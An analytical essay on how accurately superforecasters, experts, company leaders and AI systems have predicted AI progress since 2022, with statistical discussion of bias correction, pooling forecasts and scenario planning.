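Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

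| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same improvement in language models led to all four of these results, so they count as little more than one large forecasting error. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' probabilities a 1 in 500 chance.

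The institute's account doesn't include how often results fell inside the forecasters' intervals, but the table allows a rough estimate. If the percentages are the chances of a result at least that good, any result that a group gave less than a 10% chance lay above that group's 80% interval. Three of the four results would then have fallen outside the superforecasters' interval, and only the Olympiad result would have fallen outside the experts'.

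Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the true scores fell far into the upper tails of their forecast distributions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low, despite their good record on elections and wars.

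Across all 38 tournament questions, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, perhaps partly because of the climate questions. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were 32 and 60 times too high, respectively. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The AI results therefore don't show that forecasters underestimate technological progress in general.

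Two simple algorithms beat the individual forecasters on the 38 questions. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change algorithm would have been a poor guide to the MATH benchmark. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

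The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### What forecasters expected of 2025

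Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked people to predict results for the end of that year. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and the last column gives the share of those intervals that contained the actual value.

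| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
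| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The forecasters' 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on the five benchmarks (557 of 684), so the forecasters were well calibrated about test scores. On revenue and public concern, their intervals contained the result only 65% of the time (145 of 222), which means they were overconfident.

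That conclusion rests on only seven outcomes, however many people forecast them. Only about a third of respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 85.8% share for OSWorld may also be wrong, because it was probably calculated from an outdated result. Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, but the appendix with the interval data still uses the old figure.

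The accuracy of the FrontierMath median was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from afterwards was around 10% too high. The pooled median almost matched the result. The starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score came from Epoch AI's, which often gives lower scores. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

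Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise by 16 points, but they rose by 9. Some had argued that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, and that companies were working hard on this one. Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, expecting a rise of 27 points when scores rose by 47. Several thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. Others said only that the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend.

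Respondents underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. One cause was the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total by December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so even that forecast would have been well short.

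The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in cybersecurity, 65% in models' ability to act on their own, and 30% in biological, chemical and similar weapons. Respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

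People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, near-term accuracy gave little information about whose long-term view was better. Two people can agree that test scores will rise quickly but disagree about how well the tests measure the ability to do a job.

### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of their forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI systems have already exceeded some of the early ones.

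The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* includes forecasts, made between 20 November and 20 December 2025, of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

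Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a higher score for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, also reports a score of 53%, but that was the best earlier model's score on medium-difficulty problems, and the paper reports 0% on hard ones.

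The difference between 33% and 53% may be only three problems. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Solving eight would give 53%. The organisers also change the problems over time, so Todd's figure could come from a different set or a different model, although he doesn't say which. With only 15 problems, a model that solves a third of such problems on average would, by chance, score anywhere between 13% and 53% about 95% of the time.

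The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was too low on either figure, because the institute counts the best score and a model has already scored 33%. It is less clear how much better GPT-5.2 is than its predecessors. The same commenter points out that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number AI systems could solve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best published value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

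The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run rate since 2019. If the 80% horizon had grown at the faster rate that METR found for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would have reached nearly six hours by the end of the year. The forecasters seem to have relied on an older, slower trend rather than ignoring trends altogether.

Neither account gives the share of the panel's intervals that contained the results, so readers cannot tell how many misses fell outside the range panellists considered plausible.

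### A vote share that looked like a probability

The institute first reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Readers objected that the panellists had not given that probability, so the result needs careful interpretation.

The institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. Suppose a panellist is certain that the split will be 23% for the rapid scenario, 49% for the moderate one and 28% for the slow one. She should answer 23% for the rapid scenario, even though she is certain that most of the panel will choose another. A different panellist might think the rapid scenario is 90% likely to win the vote, but only narrowly, and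 answer 45%.

Readers also pointed out that the scenario closest to reality can still be a poor match. For example, a world with superb AI programmers but no new cancer cures might resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The panel's vote in 2030 can settle that forecast, but scoring the 23% as a probability of rapid progress would misrepresent what the experts predicted.

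### One forecaster's misses

Todd reviewed the record in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone, including himself, had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. In March 2025, he had published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. By his own count, about three of the article's informal projections for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow.

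He then joined the institute's panel and made formal forecasts. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was at 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average but still too low. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where he predicted six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine.

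Todd counts three of his five panel forecasts as inside his intervals, and the other two predicted progress that was too slow. He doesn't say what probability he assigned to the intervals. If they were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time, so the count is weak evidence about whether his intervals were too narrow. Two of the three successes are also provisional, because Todd was writing before the end of 2026.

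Reviewing forecasts early makes it more likely that they will seem too cautious. A forecast of a year-end figure can be proved too low as soon as the real figure passes it, but can't be proved too high until the year ends. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast for all frontier companies was $225 billion. He thinks that may be too high, but in October he couldn't yet count it as a miss. Early review can't explain the size of the error on FrontierMath, though, where AI came within three points of the level Todd had forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

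Todd attributes his inaccurate forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also projected benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, steady progress would next take a score of 10% to about 20%, but he had been expecting something closer to 12%. Doubling is only possible when scores are low, as they were at first on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, since a score of 60% can't double. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

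### A famous mathematics problem

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated the result, and Todd says validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the solution came about 28 years before the median forecast date.

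A median date alone doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be. If they thought each year had the same chance of bringing a solution, provided none had come earlier, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026, and the result would fall outside an 80% interval. Their answers may have given the first few years a higher or lower chance than that.

Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He now calls this forecast "woefully off", which is true only if the proof is correct. In that case his Brier penalty is 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. If the proof fails and no AI solves such a problem by the deadline, the penalty is 0.005. A forecaster scoring this prediction should leave the question open until mathematicians have checked the proof.

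In 2025, the expert panel answered an easier question, which was whether AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, the top quarter gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. A valid proof would make the 60% look reasonable, but because the question runs to 2040, we can't tell from the forecasts how many experts expected such a result as early as 2026.

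Almost nobody predicted the 2026 claim. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who made a similar forecast in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

Todd also writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but the Economist article he links to reports this only as a claim by OpenAI. FrontierMath is better evidence, because its problems have known answers that a computer can check. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, and a score of 94% in 2026 is already close. So most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, whether or not the Navier–Stokes proof holds up. However, solving problems with known answers doesn't show that AI can find new ideas.

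### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by roughly 26% over the coming decades.

In a June 2026 interview, Hinton gave two reasons for his error. He had expected hospitals to need fewer radiologists because AI helps them read scans faster and more cheaply, but hospitals do more scans instead. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who spent all his time reading scans and never talked to patients. Hinton says about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans now have federal approval. His forecast of AI's capabilities was early but right about the direction, while his employment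 forecast failed to account for how hospitals would respond and what else radiologists do.

The heads of AI companies have made some of the most prominent failed forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the work of a small independent website, tracks 11 well-known predictions. By 4 September 2026, five had come due and one was correct, a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Hinton's was among the four misses. The others were these:

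- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk of xAI predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The success rate is only one in five, but the site deliberately collects the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be bold. Some are also hard to score. Altman's forecast has no agreed threshold, so a single company using an agent for some of its work might count. In December 2024, Musk wrote only that the outcome he predicted was "increasingly likely", which could mean a probability of 30%. Company leaders rarely give probabilities or intervals, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they are.

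Todd is kinder, saying that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18, which means multiplying their timelines by one to three. Under this rule, Musk's forecast of about a year extends to the end of 2027, so his miss doesn't yet disprove the rule. Tripling Hinton's five years extends his forecast to 2031, but that would not have made it correct, because the number of radiologists is rising.

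The scenario *AI 2027* is a better test of aggressive forecasting because it makes many specific numerical predictions and its creators have graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that the forecast quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year brings roughly the progress that the scenario expected in eight months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these worse measures. In July, with more data, they revised their estimate to about 75%.

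*AI 2027* was moderately too fast overall, while the expert panel's medians for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too slow by years. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. *AI 2027* describes only the path its creators considered most likely, so it has no intervals to check.

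Some critics think that forecasters of fast progress have been wrong about something more important, its economic effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who expected AI to improve very quickly were right, but asks why the growth and job losses that many of them also expected have not appeared. The evidence so far supports him on employment, though most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had not expected large effects on jobs or output by now. But revenue and everyday use have grown faster than predicted. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

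Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, goes further and calls projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark". He doesn't tally the forecasts he has in mind, and several of the best known are not due yet. In January 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist by 2026 or 2027, so critics can't call his forecast wrong until the end of 2027.

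## Whether past errors call for wider forecasts or shifted ones

Most forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 were too low. A forecaster should now raise her central estimate if those forecasts were centred too low, and widen her intervals if their only fault was that their intervals were too narrow.

To tell whether past forecasts were off-centre or too narrow, a forecaster can measure each miss in standard deviations of its forecast. If a forecast had a centre of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a result of 55% is a miss of +1.5. Over a long record, a good forecaster's misses average about zero and have a standard deviation of about 1. An average well above zero means that the centres were too low. The same record can also have a standard deviation well above 1, which means that the intervals were too narrow.

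On a bell curve, the superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament correspond to misses of about +1.3, +1.5, +0.8 and +2.0 standard deviations, an average of +1.4. The experts' misses average about +0.75. The superforecasters' misses are close together, but this doesn't show that their forecasts were centred in the wrong place rather than too narrow, because the four results had a common cause and the misses would have clustered either way. If the four results amount to one, the record contains a single miss of +1.4. A forecaster with neither fault would miss by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in six.

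### How much each correction gains

Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster's centre is off by *b* standard deviations, but she doesn't know in which direction, so she keeps her centre and chooses a spread *s*. The average squared distance between the result and her centre is 1 + *b*², because ordinary scatter contributes 1 and the misplaced centre contributes *b*². Leaving out a constant, her expected loss under the logarithmic score is

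ln *s* + (1 + *b*²)/(2*s*²)

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives *s*² = 1 + *b*², so her best spread is √(1 + *b*²), which is 41% wider than before if *b* is 1. This is the law of total variance again, with the unknown direction of the error replacing the unknown forecasting model.

If she knows the direction, she can move her centre by *b* and keep the original spread. Her loss is then ½ ln(1 + *b*²) lower than with the best widened forecast, a difference of 0.35 nats when *b* is 1. The table gives the loss compared with a forecast that has the right centre and spread.

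| Error of the centre (*b*) | Loss if she does nothing | Best widening factor | Loss after widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 nats | 1.12 | 0.11 nats |
| 1 | 0.50 nats | 1.41 | 0.35 nats |
| 1.4 | 0.98 nats | 1.72 | 0.54 nats |
| 2 | 2.00 nats | 2.24 | 0.80 nats |

Widening a forecast removes little of the loss from a small bias but more than half the loss from a large one. Shifting the forecast by the size of the bias removes all the loss if the direction is right, but doubles the error if the direction is wrong. When the bias *b* is 1, a shift in the wrong direction produces a loss of 2 nats, four times the loss from leaving the forecast unchanged.

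A forecaster will usually be fairly sure of the direction of her error, but not certain. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her next forecast will be one standard deviation too low and a 20% chance that it will be one too high. On average she expects to be 0.6 standard deviations too low, so she should raise the centre of her forecast by that much. Her remaining doubt about the direction adds 64% to the variance, so she should also increase her standard deviation by 28%.

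### Why the record justifies a smaller correction

Benchmark results tend to rise together, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty independent results would. If every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, then *n* results are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones for estimating the error in the centre of the forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty benchmarks are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks is worth more than two.

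When past errors are correlated, a forecaster should also shift her forecasts less and widen them more. Suppose she expected her bias to be around zero, on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, before she saw four misses averaging +1.4. If the four are independent, her best estimate of the bias is 1.1, and she should widen her spread by only 10% to cover her remaining doubt about it. If their correlation is 0.8, they give her about as much information as 1.2 independent results, so her estimate falls to 0.76 and she should widen by 21%. The 0.8 is a guess, but a better one than the zero correlation she would assume by treating the results as independent.

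The choice of questions also limits what the evidence can show. People write forecasting questions about benchmarks that AI systems still fail and look likely to improve on, and developers work hardest on those same benchmarks. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy tested for systematic optimism or pessimism in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Its author warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. Even if the results are right, they support raising forecasts of benchmark scores but don't show that forecasters underestimate abilities nobody is training for.

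A correction learned in one period can also overshoot in the next. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for three of the five benchmarks were about right or too high. A forecaster who had responded to the 2022 tournament by raising every central estimate by a standard deviation would have done worse on those three, though better on Cybench and OSWorld. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, five results came in above the median forecast. Unbiased forecasters would get five or more such results about 23% of the time, even if the questions were independent.

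Scott Alexander discussed the problem with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports on Astral Codex Ten that experts are divided. Some see the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 as a single correlated failure and expect forecasts to return to normal accuracy. If they are right, future errors should average zero, with no run of overestimates to offset the earlier errors. Others suspect that AI is an unusual field, where adjusting slightly from a historical base rate works worse than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Forecasters have much better grounds for shifting their forecasts if they can name what caused the past errors and check whether it is still operating than if they have only noticed the pattern.

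### Two causes behind one forecaster's misses

Todd found two mistakes in his own forecasts, and they call for different corrections. The first was to forecast something halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024.

A forecaster might compromise by predicting growth halfway between METR's fastest and slowest rates. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles 4.1 times in a year, and one that doubles every 196 days doubles 1.9 times, so she would predict 3 doublings. If the faster trend holds, the result is 1.1 doublings above her forecast, and the horizon is more than twice as long as she predicted. But if she gives the two trends equal weight and each has a standard deviation of one doubling, her combined forecast has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The result is then only 0.75 standard deviations above her central estimate, which is an ordinary miss for a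 sound forecast. She will see similar misses on many benchmarks in the same year, because the same trend drives them all.

After that year, she should give the faster trend more weight, which raises her next forecast. If she then raises it again because last year's forecasts were too low, she counts the same evidence twice. Todd says he also gave too little weight to a further acceleration. Neither trend includes that possibility, so accounting for it requires a third model.

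Todd also mistakenly thought about benchmark gains in percentage points. Projecting by doubling works only at low scores, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The odds, which are the share of questions the system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, have no upper limit. The logarithm of the odds is called the logit, and equal steps on a logit scale multiply the odds by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04.

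| Starting score | After adding 2 points | After doubling | After multiplying the odds by 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 30% | 32% | 60% | 47% |
| 60% | 62% | impossible | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | impossible | 95% |

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% just before OpenAI announced o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. An equal rise over the next year would have taken it to 79% if measured in percentage points, or 96% if measured on the logit scale. The best score reached 94% by September 2026. The logit forecast was closer, but whether a forecaster counted the o3 jump as part of the trend mattered far more than which scale she used. If she had started from the 24% that OpenAI reported with the announcement, she would have predicted 57% in points and 60% on the logit scale. Each of these forecasts also relies on a trend fitted to only two scores, which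 is very little data.

Whether a forecaster appears biased can depend on the scale used to measure her errors. Suppose she twice predicts a time horizon of four hours, and the results are two hours and eight hours. Her errors are −2 and +4 hours, so she seems to guess an hour too low on average, but measured in doublings they are −1 and +1, which average to zero. For quantities without a ceiling, such as revenue or time horizons, she should check her record on a logarithmic scale before shifting her forecasts. For test scores she should use a logit scale, although faulty questions can put the real ceiling below 100%.

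### When forecasters disagree

A planner who consults a panel of experts has to decide whether their disagreement should make the combined forecast wider. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across all the questions on which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. Combining everyone's distributions therefore gives a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a typical expert.

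The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. When Murphy and colleagues averaged the experts' full distributions, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, a range 44% wider. Disagreement between experts accounted for 35% of the variation in the forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030, so it grew faster than the experts' own uncertainty.

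A linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities. The alternative is to average each percentile separately, including the median. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, compare these methods for epidemic forecasts. In their example, one model predicts 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10, and another predicts 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging percentiles gives a single bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean, but it keeps both peaks and has a standard deviation of 12.7.

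Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between averaging percentiles and the linear pool based on why forecasters disagree. Averaging percentiles suits forecasters who are making noisy estimates of the same thing, because their high and low guesses should cancel. If they are instead describing different possible futures, their disagreement is real uncertainty, which the linear pool preserves.

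Long-range AI forecasts usually look more like descriptions of different possible futures. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to automate research in 2028, give or take a year, because she thinks AI will speed up its own development. Another expects it in 2050, give or take five years, because she thinks it won't. If "give or take" means one standard deviation and the dates mark the ends of years, the linear pool, which averages their probabilities, gives a 49% chance by the end of 2030. Averaging percentiles instead gives 2039, give or take three years, and a chance of about 0.1% by the end of 2030. Neither forecaster believes that combined forecast, and a planner who used it would in effect ignore the first forecaster's view that automation by 2030 is likely.

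*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that the linear pool lacks the flexibility to correct the spread of the forecasts that go into it. Howerton and colleagues cite results showing that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, and so miscalibrated, unless the forecasts are all identical. If the individual forecasts are too narrow, however, the extra width can compensate. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), the result depends on how many forecasts there are, how overconfident they are and how much their centres differ. Overconfident forecasters who agree with one another can still produce an overconfident pool.

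In the survey about 2025, respondents were well calibrated on the five benchmarks, so pooling their distributions would probably have made the combined forecast too wide. Their intervals on revenue were too narrow, so pooling would have helped there. When a few extreme forecasts cause most of the excess width, a planner can drop the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging, or take the median.

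On yes-or-no questions, forecasters can also push the average probability closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains when this works, using the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who has seen one flip land heads should give a two-thirds chance that the next flip will too. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be two-thirds. If they saw different flips and both flips landed heads, it should be three-quarters, because together they have more evidence than either has alone.

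Extremizing has improved group forecasts in practice, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that a plain average of probabilities tends not to be extreme enough. But extremizing suits people with separate information, and AI forecasters mostly read the same announcements and charts. It also magnifies shared errors. The superforecasters' average probability for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament was 9.7%, and all four happened. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5, a moderate amount of extremizing, would have lowered that average to 3.4%. Someone who suspects that a whole group's forecasts are too low should correct for that before extremizing, or not extremize at all.

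### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, forecasters could also ask AI systems for predictions. These systems search for news, work through a question and often combine answers from several language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place.

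Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasts to clients, objected to the ForecastBench claim in *Not So Fast*, noting that the human predictions date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, although they do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison extrapolates from those forecasts and becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that models copy market prices, because an earlier model's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. *The copier line* examined 527 entries on the benchmark and found none that beat the market price after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that models may copy forecasts from human prediction sites, and adds that benchmarks can reward strategic gambling. A win in one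 tournament is therefore weaker evidence than a long record.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same live questions to its professional forecasters and to bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining all 274 bots instead of the best ten left the bots 12 points behind the professionals, so pooling more forecasters doesn't always improve the forecast.

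These systems match human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they aren't good at forecasting AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He asked the Forecasting Research Institute's experts whether a system would do better if told to assume that AI progress will be fast. They said the system just raises its estimates for every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies. Asking several systems may not help much, since many are built on the same few language models and are likely to make the same errors.

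Planners often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack if governments start to license the largest models. When the institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expect them to improve gradually. Even a correct answer could mislead a planner. Governments might introduce licensing in response to an attack, so attacks and licensing would tend to occur together even if licensing prevents some attacks. To test whether AI systems can separate cause from coincidence, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the result.

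## Planning with scenarios

Planners can prepare for very capable AI without first agreeing on how likely it is. They write several scenarios, each a coherent description of one possible future, and check how well their plan would work in each.

Suppose a manager at a tax authority has to replace its old software. She can sign a seven-year contract with a firm that supplies programmers, or pay more to hire them a year at a time. She starts by writing down that decision, because a scenario helps her only if something in it would change what she does. She then lists the factors that could make either choice go badly, such as how long a software project AI systems can finish, what they cost, whether the law lets them handle taxpayers' records, and how many of her own staff will retire. She can predict retirements fairly well from her staff's ages, so she uses the same number in every scenario.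 AI's capability limit and the law matter most and are the hardest to predict, so she considers two outcomes for each and combines them into four scenarios.

| | The law lets AI handle tax records | The law forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI stops at week-long projects** | AI speeds up the programmers, but the authority still needs most of them | The authority works much as it does today |
| **AI completes year-long projects** | AI could rebuild the system in months | Other employers need fewer programmers, so wages fall, but the authority still needs people |

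The long contract works well in the top row. In the bottom row, it means either paying people who have little to do or paying more than the current wage. The manager might therefore ask for the right to leave the contract after three years, which neither of her original options included. Finally, she chooses signs to watch for, such as a draft law on tax records or an independent test in which an AI system finishes a month-long software project.

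Herman Kahn and other analysts at RAND wrote scenarios in the 1950s to work out how a nuclear war might begin and develop. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Pierre Wack, who led the work there, described it in two 1985 articles in the Harvard Business Review. His team had shown managers a scenario in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, shortly before this happened in October 1973. Shell's success is the most famous argument for the method, but it is one case, and people rarely retell cases in which scenarios didn't help.

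### Government scenarios for AI in 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that departments can use to test their policies. The office built them from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who develops it and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What else happens |
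|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, and few jobs lost outside certain sectors |
| Open Frontier | Same | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best, and criminals use them widely |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
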